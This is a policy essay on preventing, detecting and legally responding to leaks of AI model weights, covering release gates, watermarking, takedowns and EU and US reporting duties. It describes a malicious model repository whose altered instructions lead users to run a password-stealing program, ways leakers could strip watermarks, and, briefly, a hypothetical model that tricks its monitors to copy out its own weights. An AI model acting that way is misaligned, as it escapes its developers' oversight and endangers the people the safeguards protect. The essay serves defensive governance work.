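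The procedure had a small gap because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final checkpoint, which they said had similar capabilities to the finished model. The model card used the release version, so its figures differ slightly. Testing an earlier checkpoint is reasonable when hostile fine-tuning takes weeks, but somebody then has to confirm that later training didn't change the results. OpenAI also consulted outside experts on its fine-tuning and listed in an appendix which of their recommendations it had adopted and which it had not.

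### A release gate, step by step

Requiring approval doesn't prevent unauthorised releases if staff can upload files without it or upload different files from the ones approved. A release gate is a series of steps that files must pass before they become public. In the table, "documented" means a company or the EU's Code of Practice has described the step. "Proposal" means the step adapts ordinary software practice, though some developers may already use it without saying so.

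| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A named person or body decides | Documented: Microsoft's board had to approve models, and signatories to the EU's Code define who is responsible for managing serious risks |
| Testers examine the exact checkpoint, including after hostile fine-tuning | Documented for gpt-oss, with some of the tests on a near-final checkpoint |
| A second person approves | Documented at Anthropic for access to weights; a proposal for publication |
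| A cryptographic hash ties the approval to the files | Proposal |
| Only a separate account can publish | Proposal |
| The files spend a period in private on the publishing site | Proposal |

The company should name in advance who can approve a release, so that engineers know whose approval they need. The written approval should state which version the company will publish, where and when. It should also record the consent of any partners with a right to object.

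The second approver should check the evidence independently of the first. Suppose each of two people overlooks one serious mistake in ten. If they work independently, both will overlook the same mistake one time in a hundred. If the second simply trusts the first, the rate stays at one in ten. The second approver should also be free to refuse without harming their career, which is difficult if they report to the person who wants the release.

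A hash, a short number calculated from a file's contents, links the approvers' decision to particular files. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash. Changing even one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The testers calculate the hash of the checkpoint they tested, and the approvers sign it. Just before publication, the upload system calculates the hash again and stops if the two don't match. For a two-terabyte model, this calculation takes about 33 minutes at one gigabyte a second.

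This check would catch the mistake if an engineer selected the helpful-only version, even if that version had the right name and size. It would confirm that the selected model was the approved one, but not that the approved model was safe.

A release also contains other files, such as instructions and software, so the approvers need a list of every file with its hash. The upload system should reject anything that isn't on the list. Someone should write down the expected files before running the script that generates the hashes, because a script that lists everything in the folder would also include a stray checkpoint. This kind of check would probably have stopped the release of the source map in the Claude Code package.

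Separate publishing credentials make the approval step hard to forget. The researchers who build a model would not have the password to the company's Hugging Face account. An automated release service would hold it and upload only files with two valid signatures. The WizardLM-2 team's upload would have failed under this arrangement, and they would have had to ask why. Changes to the service itself would also need two people, as with the rules on access to weights.

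Credentials of this kind don't stop someone who already has the files from posting them through a personal account, and they don't stop a model that finds another way out of its test environment. The company still has to restrict which people and software can read the weights.

In the last step, the service uploads the files to a private page for perhaps two days. An employee who didn't prepare the release downloads them as a member of the public would, checks the hashes, runs the model and repeats a few safety tests. The employee might find that the model no longer refuses anything, or that the instructions mention an unreleased product. The decision-maker makes the page public only after these checks. A single wrong setting could publish the files early, so the service should upload them to the private page only after the approvers have signed.

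The full process is slow, and a developer that publishes dozens of small models will want a shorter one for plainly harmless ones. Deciding which models qualify is difficult, and if each team classifies its own, a team in a hurry may put a capable model in the wrong category. The body that approves releases should therefore set the categories, and a model whose category is unclear should go through the full process.

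### When leadership ignores its own framework

A release gate restrains employees much better than it restrains the people who can replace the approvers. For example, a company may say in a published framework that it will withhold models above a certain level of risk, but its chief executive could still order the release of one.

If an order to release the weights breaks the company's own rules, the release is unauthorised. But if management has the authority to amend the framework and does so first, the release is authorised, even if it looks reckless. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, critics could at least see the changes and criticise them. Publishing first and amending the framework afterwards is worse, because the board, the staff and the public can't object in time to stop the release.

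Outsiders will often be unable to tell whether a company has broken its framework. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced open-weight models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own framework, though the framework had not promised one. Meta may have done the assessment privately, so this does not prove a breach, but nobody outside the company could check. They regard this lack of verification as a basic weakness of voluntary frameworks.

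A new Illinois law should make breaches easier to establish. According to Transformer, it will require outside auditors from January 2028 to check whether AI companies follow their own safety plans, but not whether those plans are adequate. Audits may discourage executives from skipping steps, but they may also encourage companies to write vaguer plans. A legal duty to report before a release could give regulators an earlier warning.

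A board has the strongest formal powers. It can reserve for itself the decision to publish the most capable models, require a report from the safety committee beforehand, and dismiss a chief executive who publishes a model without permission. Most boards meet only a few times a year, so these powers are of little use unless someone has to notify the directors several days before a release. The private period at the end of the release gate could provide time for this notice. If a founder controls most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors, they may hesitate to use their powers.

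A safety committee can stop a release if the company needs its approval, at least until somebody overrules or dismisses its members. A committee that only gives advice can put its objection in writing and hope that the executives don't want to be seen ignoring it. In a dispute, a committee is more useful if its members can take an objection straight to the board, and if the chief executive can't remove them without the board's agreement.

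Staff who object can refuse to sign the approval or run the upload. Management can give the job to someone else, but that takes time and leaves a record. A specific objection is harder to dismiss than a general one. For example, a director can check in an afternoon whether it's true that "we have not tested this checkpoint after fine-tuning, and our framework requires it." If managers won't listen, employees can go to the board or, with the protection from retaliation in the EU's Code, to the authorities, and they can prove that a test is missing without copying the weights.

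Leaders sometimes accept delay without being forced. After the GitHub posting, OpenAI stopped using its internal model, although no law required it to. An OpenAI employee known as Roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had withdrawn "a well loved system" even though doing so hurt its own research. However, the company could restore that model a few weeks later, and could have withdrawn it again if the new safeguards had failed. Published weights cannot be withdrawn, so a director or employee who thinks a release would break the company's framework has to win the argument before the upload.

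## What can be done once weights are public

A developer that finds its weights online cannot get them back, but it can check that the files are genuine, find out which copy leaked, slow the spread and warn the people most at risk. Much of this depends on preparation, because a developer cannot watermark a copy that has already leaked, or remove dangerous material from the training data after the model has been trained.

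### Checking that the files are genuine

A supposed leak may be a hoax. The Hugging Face page *numbat*, online on 1 November 2026, offers what its uploader, burner22, calls an unfinished Anthropic model with about 14 trillion weights, but nobody appears to have confirmed this. As evidence, the uploader cites the name "numbat" in the Claude Code source that Anthropic accidentally published in March, and the files' consistency with one another. But anyone who read the leaked code could have borrowed the name, and a careful hoaxer could fill consistent files with meaningless numbers. The uploader's table of contents lists only the first of 772 parts. Hugging Face still counted 5,846 downloads in a month.

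The developer can usually tell quickly whether posted weights are its own, because the hash of an exact copy will match one in its records. Outsiders can make the same check for models that are already public. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum about a private file-sharing site, compared all 33 models in the site's catalogue with the originals on Hugging Face and found that the hashes matched.

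If the leaker has quantised or retrained the model, its hash will no longer match the original's, and the developer has to compare the weights themselves. An altered copy still has nearly the same numbers as the original at the same positions in each layer, whereas the numbers in a separately trained model are unrelated. Outsiders without the original weights can only test how the model behaves, which is weaker evidence because many models behave alike.

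Whoever does the checking should use an isolated machine. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a report on the Russian site iXBT, describes five malicious repositories that a researcher named Düzgün found among 3.27 million on Hugging Face. In the best-studied case, the attackers had added a Windows program to the end of a model file, after the weights, in a part that the software that runs models doesn't read. They had also changed the model's hidden instructions so that each answer began with a command that would extract the program and start it. The model otherwise worked normally. A user who ran the command would have installed software that steals passwords and takes screenshots. People had downloaded the five repositories 2,428 times, and a famous leaked model would attract many more downloads. The loading instructions on the numbat page also include a setting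 that runs the uploader's code.

The developer then has to decide whether to publicly confirm a genuine leak. Confirming it helps defenders, but everyone else also learns that the files are worth downloading. Staying silent avoids this only if the developer also stays silent about hoaxes. If it normally denies hoaxes within a day, people will soon notice the missing denial and suspect that the leak is real.

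### How a forensic watermark works

A developer that has given copies to 40 recipients will want to know which copy leaked. If each copy contains slightly different weights, the leaked file's hash is enough to identify the copy, as long as the leaker posted it unchanged. A forensic watermark is meant to identify the copy even after someone has altered it.

The watermark is a pattern of small changes to the weights that encodes a label. In their paper on compressing stolen weights, Brown and colleagues used a 128-bit label that could record when and where a copy was made. Their program first adds check bits to the label so that it can correct errors later. It then selects weights at random from one layer and gives each bit its own random pattern of plus and minus signs across all of them. To record a 1, it adds a small step to the weights marked plus and subtracts the step from those marked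 minus. To record a 0, it does the opposite.

Suppose the label is 1 followed by 0, the step is 0.01 and the selected weights are 0.02, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. The first bit has the pattern + + − −, and the second has + − + −. Adding the first pattern and subtracting the second raises the second weight by 0.02, lowers the third by 0.02 and leaves the other two unchanged. The marked weights are 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and 0.03.

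To read the label, the developer applies each pattern's signs to the marked weights and adds up the results. The first pattern gives 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.03 = 0.01, which is positive, so the first bit is 1. The second gives 0.02 − 0.01 − 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.03, which is negative, so the second bit is 0. Reading the label requires the secret positions and patterns, but not the original weights.

Four weights would be too few in practice, because the original values could easily outweigh the mark. With many weights, the original values mostly cancel each other out while the mark keeps adding up. Brown and colleagues chose a step that made each bit's total six times the typical total from the original weights alone. They also tried to protect the mark from retraining by using a small batch of text to calculate which way training would push the selected weights, then removing any part of the mark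 that lies in that direction.

### How well watermarks survive

Marking took 0.1 seconds on an Nvidia A100 chip once the weights and data were loaded, so a developer could easily give every recipient a different mark. Brown and colleagues retrained the marked model on 1.2 million tokens, with training step sizes that varied by a factor of 100. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong afterwards, and the error correction recovered the whole label.

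The margin for error may be smaller than this suggests. The scheme has 64 check bits in a block of 511, which guarantees that it can correct about seven wrong bits, or 1.4%. An error rate close to 3% would mean about 15 wrong bits. The label might still be recoverable, because much of the block is padding that the developer already knows, but a more heavily altered copy could exceed the limit. A developer could reduce this risk by repeating the label in several layers.

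The test was also mild. Brown and colleagues marked only one layer, assuming that others would behave similarly, and did not test attempts to remove the mark. Elsewhere in the paper, they restored a heavily compressed model by retraining it on a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many as in the watermark test. They do not report whether a mark would survive compression and retraining. This is a serious gap because a thief trying to get weights past an egress limit would have good reason to compress them.

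A leaker could also reorder the units within a layer and adjust the surrounding layers to match, which would leave the model's answers the same but move the marked weights to new positions. The developer could probably undo this by aligning the leaked copy with the original. Brown and colleagues studied similar rearrangements as a defence against thieves and found that a thief could largely reverse them, even without the original.

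The leaked copy of Miqu was both quantised and watermarked, but the leak doesn't settle whether watermarks survive quantisation. In *Might consider attribution*, the public thread that Mistral's Arthur Mensch started on the leaked model's page, a user asked whether the leaker had quantised the model to avoid the watermark. Another replied that Mistral itself had given partners a quantised version. If so, Mistral could have added the watermark after quantising.

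### What a watermark proves

A recovered label identifies the copy that leaked, but not the person who leaked it. If 50 employees of a customer could read the file, all 50 remain suspects, as does any intruder who had broken into the customer's network. The developer needs the customer's access logs to narrow the list, so a contract that requires the customer to keep logs makes the watermark more useful. If an employee of the developer took the original before anyone marked it, the leaked copy would have no label.

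A guilty recipient might also claim that the developer had invented the mark. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) describes forging attacks, in which someone finds a secret key that makes the weights appear to contain a chosen mark, without changing the weights. Its proposed method, NeuralMark, makes this harder by hashing the key to produce the mark, then using the mark to select which weights to change. A forger can no longer choose the mark and the key separately. A developer could also deposit a hash of its key with an independent party before sending out any copies, then reveal the key in a dispute to show that it was not made up after the leak.

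Watermarks may deter some leakers, but only those who know about them, so a developer should tell recipients that their copies are marked without explaining how. They won't deter someone who doesn't mind being identified. Once the files are public, the mark helps the developer hold someone responsible and avoid trusting the same recipient again, but it doesn't disable or recall any copies.

### Takedowns and torrents

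After the LLaMA leak in March 2023, Hugging Face complied with Meta's takedown requests, but people kept sharing the torrents, so anyone determined to get the model could still download it.

Fast action could achieve more with a much larger model. Nobody else in a torrent has a complete copy until the first uploader has sent every piece. At 100 megabits a second, this takes about three hours for the largest LLaMA model (130 gigabytes) and 44 hours for a two-terabyte model. If an internet provider cuts off the uploader before then, the others may have only an incomplete set of files, which is of little use. An uploader with a connection ten times as fast would need less than five hours for the two-terabyte model, so the developer must know in advance whom to contact, even at night.

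Since 2023 people have built archives to keep models available. *LibreAGI* describes a private site that gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy remains. At the end of November 2026 the site's public catalogue held about 936 gigabytes, and 23 of its 33 models had been modified to remove refusals. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links to open models "that can never be taken down". Both sites present themselves as archives of openly published models, and neither is evidence of a leak. Their methods would work equally well for leaked files, but a single two-terabyte model would take up more space than the private site's whole public catalogue.

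Takedown requests can still remove the most convenient copies. Freire reports in *AI code leak exposes the fault lines of copyright* that Anthropic's requests removed over 8,000 copies from GitHub after the Claude Code leak. Such requests mainly reduce casual use, but they also warn companies that might otherwise assume they can freely build on the files.

Mistral, by contrast, did not ask for Miqu's removal. Many users in the thread praised the company, and some took its tolerance as a reason to ask for the original, more precise weights, arguing that it had nothing left to lose. One user, who considered the model stolen, was angry at these demands and said that other companies would have sent takedown requests and possibly sued.

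Takedown requests might have drawn more attention to the files without removing them from private computers. But a developer that tolerates one leak may find it harder to convince potential leakers or a judge that it takes secrecy seriously.

### Copyright

Takedown requests to American sites usually rely on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. A site that promptly removes material after a copyright complaint is protected from liability for having hosted it, so it has good reason to comply without checking whether the complaint is valid. If the uploader objects, the site can restore the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. An anonymous leaker is unlikely to object, since this requires giving a name and address. Someone who reposts the files on principle might object, and the developer would then have to defend its claim in court.

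The claim might fail because it is doubtful that copyright covers weights. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent but describes protection as unlikely, because copyright requires a human author. People write the training program and choose the data, but an automatic process sets the weights. A developer could reply that its staff made many creative choices, but those choices affect the weights only indirectly, and nobody decided what any particular weight should be.

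Source code is a safer basis for a complaint than weights. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide to American law, explains that code by a human author may qualify for copyright, while weights are a matter for trade secret law. A developer can complain with more confidence about its own software or documentation if they were leaked with the weights, but the leaker can respond by posting the weights alone.

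European law seems to offer little more. *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, concludes that copyright does not protect a trained model as such, and that the EU's special database right does not cover it either.

Courts have paid more attention to whether weights are a copy of the works used in training. In November 2025 the High Court in London held in Getty Images' case against Stability AI that the weights of Stable Diffusion were not. ITLawCo's *Getty v Stability* argues that this preserves developers' freedom to license and distribute checkpoints. For American law, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) finds that the Copyright Act does not settle the question, and that much depends on whether someone can reliably reproduce a work from the weights. If weights can contain copies, copyright holders might be able to demand the removal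 of a leaked model even though its developer could not. Developers are unlikely to encourage this argument, since copyright holders could also use it against them.

### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade secret law fits weights better because it doesn't require a human author. It protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Dreyfus says the required steps include technical access controls, confidentiality clauses and suitable internal organisation. A developer that hands out copies casually may fail to qualify. Mensch's remark that Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly" could have weakened a trade secret claim by the company.

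The main weakness of a trade secret claim is that publication can destroy the secret. The developer may still have a strong case against the leaker, and against a company that downloaded the files on the first day knowing where they came from, but the case becomes weaker as the files spread. In 2004 a California appeals court held that the evidence did not justify an injunction to stop a man from publishing a program that unlocked DVDs. Others had already posted the program widely, and the information had probably lost its secrecy by the time the owners went to court. Weights could lose their secrecy within days, so a developer has to be ready to sue almost immediately. If a thief keeps the weights private, they remain a trade secret. This is one of the few respects in which theft is easier to remedy than publication, provided the developer can find the thief.

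Contracts avoid the doubts about copyright and secrecy, because a recipient can promise not to share a file whatever its legal status. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence. The developer can claim damages from the customer whose copy leaked, using the watermark as evidence, but not from people who later download the files and never signed a contract. A licence file posted alongside the weights may not bind them either, particularly if copyright doesn't protect the weights.

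Damages also depend on what the recipient can pay. A university could not compensate a developer for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The parties can agree on a fixed sum in advance, which avoids arguments about how much the developer lost, but a small recipient may refuse to sign or go bankrupt. The most useful clauses may be those that require the recipient to report a loss of the weights within hours, preserve its logs and help with the investigation, because the developer benefits from these even if the recipient cannot pay.

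### Removing dangerous knowledge before a leak

Lawsuits and takedowns don't change what a downloaded model can do, and users can remove its refusal training within minutes. A developer can instead try to ensure that the model never learns the most dangerous material, so that it can't supply that material even after someone removes its refusals.

In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of this idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological weapons out of training data in two stages. They searched for documents containing suspicious terms, then used a trained classifier to judge the documents flagged by the search. This takes less compute than having the classifier read everything, and it keeps many harmless documents that the search alone would have removed. They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered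 data. The models trained on filtered data did much worse on questions chosen as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models by retraining them on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models protected by existing post-training methods. This makes sense because refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model and only discourages the model from using it, while an attacker has to teach a filtered model the subject.

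Doing so may not take much computing, however. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so 300 million tokens on a model of this size would occupy one high-end chip for about nine hours. Collecting that much relevant text is harder, though much of it is in published scientific papers. The results therefore suggest that filtering would stop a casual user and delay a competent group, but they don't show that it would stop a state.

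O'Brien and colleagues also found that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This is a large limitation because models now routinely search the web. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data for gpt-oss, but its researchers still got the high biology score after hostile fine-tuning with a browser. Filtering works better against a user who needs the model to supply everything from memory than against one who can find the papers but needs help understanding them.

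Filtering training data also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can remove texts on enhancing viruses without making the model much worse at writing emails. The ability to find software flaws is harder to remove separately, because it depends on the same knowledge as ordinary programming. Larger models may also work out some missing facts from related material, and an experiment on a model with 6.9 billion weights cannot rule this out. A biosecurity laboratory may need the knowledge that the filter removes. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for such customers, but would then have to protect that model's weights even more carefully.

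The developer whose weights would do the most harm if leaked may also be the least willing to filter its training data, because filtering would remove a dangerous ability that it can sell to approved customers through its own servers.

Developers can also train a model to resist tampering. During training, the developer repeatedly imitates an attacker who is trying to restore a harmful ability, then adjusts the weights so that the same attack would make less progress. But real attackers can use a different method. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) found that small changes to an attack could defeat defences that had looked strong in their inventors' tests. A developer that relies on such training should have outsiders attack the model, and should not assume that a safeguard will withstand new methods because it withstood earlier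 ones.

### Using the early warning

When the developer discovers a leak, it should tell defenders which checkpoint is out and what that checkpoint can do, in addition to making any report it owes to a regulator. This is much easier if the developer has already tested the model with its refusals removed. If a hospital's security team knows that the model can find flaws in a particular kind of network equipment, it can update or disconnect that equipment first, which it couldn't do if it were warned only that the model "may pose cyber risks".

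If a model is good at hacking, its developer can offer hosted access to maintainers of widely used software so that they can use the same model as attackers to search for flaws. This may give them a head start of a day or two, because they won't need to download terabytes of data or find chips to run the model. To shorten the delay between a fix and its installation, software makers should release urgent fixes to users as soon as they publish them, and organisations that normally update monthly should be ready to update overnight.

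Cloud companies can also help, because few people own enough chips to run a very large model. The developer could send these companies hashes of the leaked files and a description of the model's architecture, and ask them to refuse to run it. Changing a single weight would defeat the hash check, though renaming the files wouldn't, so the architecture may be the better clue. These checks would miss anyone with their own hardware and might require cloud companies to inspect what customers run, which many customers would resent.

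If the model was trained on internal documents, the developer should also change any passwords or access keys that might appear in them. Unlike leaked weights, a leaked password becomes useless as soon as its owner changes it.

There is much less to patch in biology. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders more strictly, and health authorities can watch for unusual outbreaks and check their stocks of medicines. These measures might catch an attempt or reduce casualties.

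## What laws and commitments require developers to prevent and disclose

The European Union expects developers of advanced models to report the loss of weights within days, even if nobody has been hurt. California and New York require large developers to publish how they protect their weights and to follow what they publish, but neither state makes them report a leak until it has caused death or injury. Illinois has adopted most of this approach and added outside audits. Voluntary commitments and company policies deal mainly with prevention.

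### The EU's security duty

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models with adequate cybersecurity and to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to meet these duties. Companies that don't sign the Code must show that they meet the duties in some other way. GPAI Safeguards, a website about the Code, reports that Meta refused to sign and that xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the commitments about weights.

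The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission's powers include recalling a model, though a recall would help little after a leak.

Signatories of the Code promise in Commitment 6 (reproduced in full in Zacherl's edition) to provide enough security to keep the risks from "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" acceptable throughout the model's lifecycle, including training. They do not guarantee that weights will never get out, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk in its safety framework. A leak is therefore evidence that a signatory's security was too weak, but it does not prove that the signatory broke the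 Code.

Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its measures are meant to stop. The goal must include insiders and the outside groups of about ten professionals described earlier, and it must reflect the current and expected capabilities of the company's models. Only the phrase "other expected threat actors" covers state hackers. A small company might reasonably leave them out, but the developer of a leading model would struggle to explain why it didn't expect them.

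Signatories can replace any of the Code's listed security measures with another that achieves the same objective. They have to justify the replacement in the Model Report they give to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The listed measures mostly concern copying and access. The Code classifies accidental leakage as an insider threat, but none of the measures requires a second person to check which files a team is about to publish. Signatories that want such a check to prevent mistaken uploads have to design it themselves.

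### The exemption and the end point

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths. A closed model might be worse than the best open one at programming and mathematics but better at designing viruses. Its developer could call it inferior overall, but the exemption would then remove protection from the ability that makes the model dangerous. Requiring the closed model to be inferior in every dangerous ability would better fit the Code's purpose.

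The exemption also doesn't require the downloadable model's developer to have approved its release. If someone leaked the most capable model in the world, on a literal reading every weaker model would be exempt while the leaked files remained available. This makes some sense, since a weaker model adds little danger once a stronger one is public. But one company's leak would then reduce its competitors' security duties, which the drafters probably did not intend. The Code could avoid this by counting only authorised releases.

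The duty to protect a model ends when its weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted", again with no mention of who published them. A leak therefore seems to end the duty for the leaked version, which is reasonable because there is little left to protect. The duty should continue for other versions, because the Code's glossary allows "model" to mean a particular version where the context requires it. A company whose ordinary checkpoint leaked would still have to guard the helpful-only one.

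### When a European report is due

Signatories to the Code must send an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office, and to national authorities where applicable, within five days of becoming aware that their model was involved. The Code expressly includes exfiltration of weights among such breaches. A reasonable suspicion is enough to start the five-day period.

The initial report covers the dates, any known harm, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. It also includes any action the company recommends to the authorities, such as warning hospitals or software makers. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident can count as resolved even if the weights stay online, because the company has to rectify the harm only "if possible".

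Other deadlines apply if the model contributes to further harm. The company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to health. A single leak could therefore lead to several reports, first about the leak itself and later about harm involving the leaked model.

The wording leaves some room to argue that the deadlines do not cover ordinary theft. They apply when the "involvement" of a model led to the breach, and a model that is simply stolen did not cause the breach. The final report also includes an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of harm done by a model. But the glossary's definition of exfiltration includes transfers by an unauthorised actor as well as by the model itself, which would make little sense if human theft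 were not reportable. A company that relied on the narrower reading would be taking a large risk.

It is harder to say whether exfiltration covers a mistake by an authorised employee, such as an engineer who is allowed to publish models but uploads the helpful-only checkpoint instead of the approved one. The definition requires the model or an "unauthorised actor" to access the weights or transfer them from secure storage. If "unauthorised" refers to a person's general permissions, the upload falls outside the definition. If it refers to the particular act, the definition applies, because the engineer had no authority to publish those files. Members of the public who download the files are certainly unauthorised, but they get them from the publishing site, not from the developer's secure storage.

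The first reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of the words, so the mistake probably isn't exfiltration. It may still be reportable, because the Code defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive list, which makes exfiltration only one kind of serious cybersecurity breach. Accidentally publishing a dangerous model could easily be another, particularly since the Code classes accidental leakage as an insider threat.

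Even if the company decides that the five-day deadline doesn't apply, it has to update its Model Report when something materially undermines its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. Losing control of a version without safeguards would normally do so. The company should complete the update within a reasonable time and give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The AI Office would therefore still learn of the mistake, but perhaps weeks later, when a warning would be less useful to defenders.

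### Three American state laws

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter might influence expectations worldwide. American states have adopted similar ideas about published frameworks, but not about reporting lost weights early.

California's SB 53, whose enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At six operations per weight per token, a model that uses all of its one trillion weights for every token would reach this threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. The heaviest duties apply to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

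A large developer has to publish a framework that describes how it secures unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Internal parties include employees, and "transfer" covers both giving a copy to a spy and posting the weights publicly. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same words but requires the developer to describe its practices "in detail".

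Both laws require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but neither sets a minimum level of security. If a developer breaks its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a fine. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. These sums are small for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training a model, so it may worry more about an official finding that it broke its own rules.

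Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its definitions closely follow those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table's Illinois deadlines come from Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

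| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework covers transfer by insiders | Yes | Yes | Very probably, given the shared definitions and structure |
| Loss of weights reportable before anyone is hurt | No | No | Probably not |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
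| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Deadline in urgent cases | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |

### Why the states wait for an injury

In California and New York, unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, is a "critical safety incident" only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A leak that has not yet hurt anyone therefore does not trigger the 24-hour deadline, even if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, because the deadline applies only to critical safety incidents.

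Unlike California's law, New York's original bill could have required developers to report an incident before anyone was hurt. The earlier text on the New York State Senate's website counted "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of weights as a safety incident if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which a legislator introduced on 6 January 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended version repealed the earlier text and omitted "inadvertent release". *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* points out that California's injury condition was also a late addition.

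There is a reasonable case for limiting which incidents developers must report. Unauthorised access could include an engineer opening a folder after changing teams, and if the law required a report of every such event, the serious ones would be hard to find. Reports about security weaknesses are also sensitive, and the agency that holds them could be hacked. But injury is a poor test of seriousness. Once the weights are public, the developer may never find out that a particular attacker used them, and by the time someone proves the link, defenders have lost the chance to prepare. New York's original test, an increased risk of critical harm, would have excluded trivial cases without requiring that someone be harmed first.

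The current laws are stricter about a model that deceives its developer than about theft. If a model uses deception to get around the developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, the developer must report it even if nobody is hurt, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke it. In New York, a developer could therefore have to file a report within 72 hours if a model tricked its monitors in order to copy out its own weights, but would not have to if a spy took the same weights.

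Other provisions may still help to reveal a leak. A large developer can't make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework, so claiming full compliance after a breach of its own rules led to a leak could break this rule. A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it makes a new frontier model available for others to use or copy. If authorised staff published a new model by mistake before the report was out, the company might have broken this requirement. The argument for a violation is weaker if an employee posted the files against orders, because the company did not make the model available.

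California protects whistleblowers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which for this purpose include a loss of weights that damages property. These employees can go to the attorney general if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke the law or created a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Failing to follow a published framework breaks the law, so a security engineer who discovers a concealed breach of the framework can report it even when the company has no duty to do so. An engineer on another team may have to rely on California's general protection for whistleblowers.

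### Four cases under each set of rules

The table applies the rules to four cases involving a large developer's most capable model. The state columns combine the three laws, whose report recipients and deadlines are given above. Under the EU Code, developers send the report to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities.

| Case | EU Code: must the developer guard against it? | EU Code: report | State laws: must the framework address it? | State laws: report |
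|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spy takes a copy and keeps it | Yes, as theft, though a state's spy only if the Security Goal covers that kind of attacker | Within five days of becoming aware | Yes, as transfer by an internal or external party | Only if death or injury results |
| An employee posts a torrent | Yes, as an unauthorised release by an insider | Within five days | Yes, as transfer by an internal party | Only if death or injury results |
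| Authorised staff upload the wrong checkpoint | Yes, as accidental leakage | Probably within five days, although it may not count as exfiltration | Probably, if staff had no authority to publish that version | Only if death or injury results, and doubtful even then |
| A customer's employee leaks the customer's copy | Yes, as an unauthorised release | Probably within five days | Probably, if a copy sent to a customer still counts as "unreleased" | Only if death or injury results |

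It is doubtful that the state laws require developers to report the third case, in which an authorised engineer makes a mistake. Their reporting rules refer to unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration, and none of these terms fits such a mistake. The original New York text would have covered it under "inadvertent release", but the amendment removed that phrase, which was the clearest reference to accidents.

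In the fourth case, the weights leave the customer's storage, not the developer's. The EU's definition of exfiltration refers to "their secure storage" without saying whose, so it is unclear whether the definition covers this case. Most of the Code's listed measures concern the developer's own systems, employees and contractors, so a developer that followed them could still send its weights to a customer with weak security. Preventing this would depend on the developer's broader promise to keep the risk of unauthorised release acceptable.

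The first reports could be due months apart. Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that a spy has taken its weights, and learns on 1 September that criminals who bought a copy have used it in an attack that injured someone. The AI Office should receive its first report by 6 March. New York would receive one by 4 September and California by 16 September. If nobody were hurt, neither state would receive a mandatory report about the theft.

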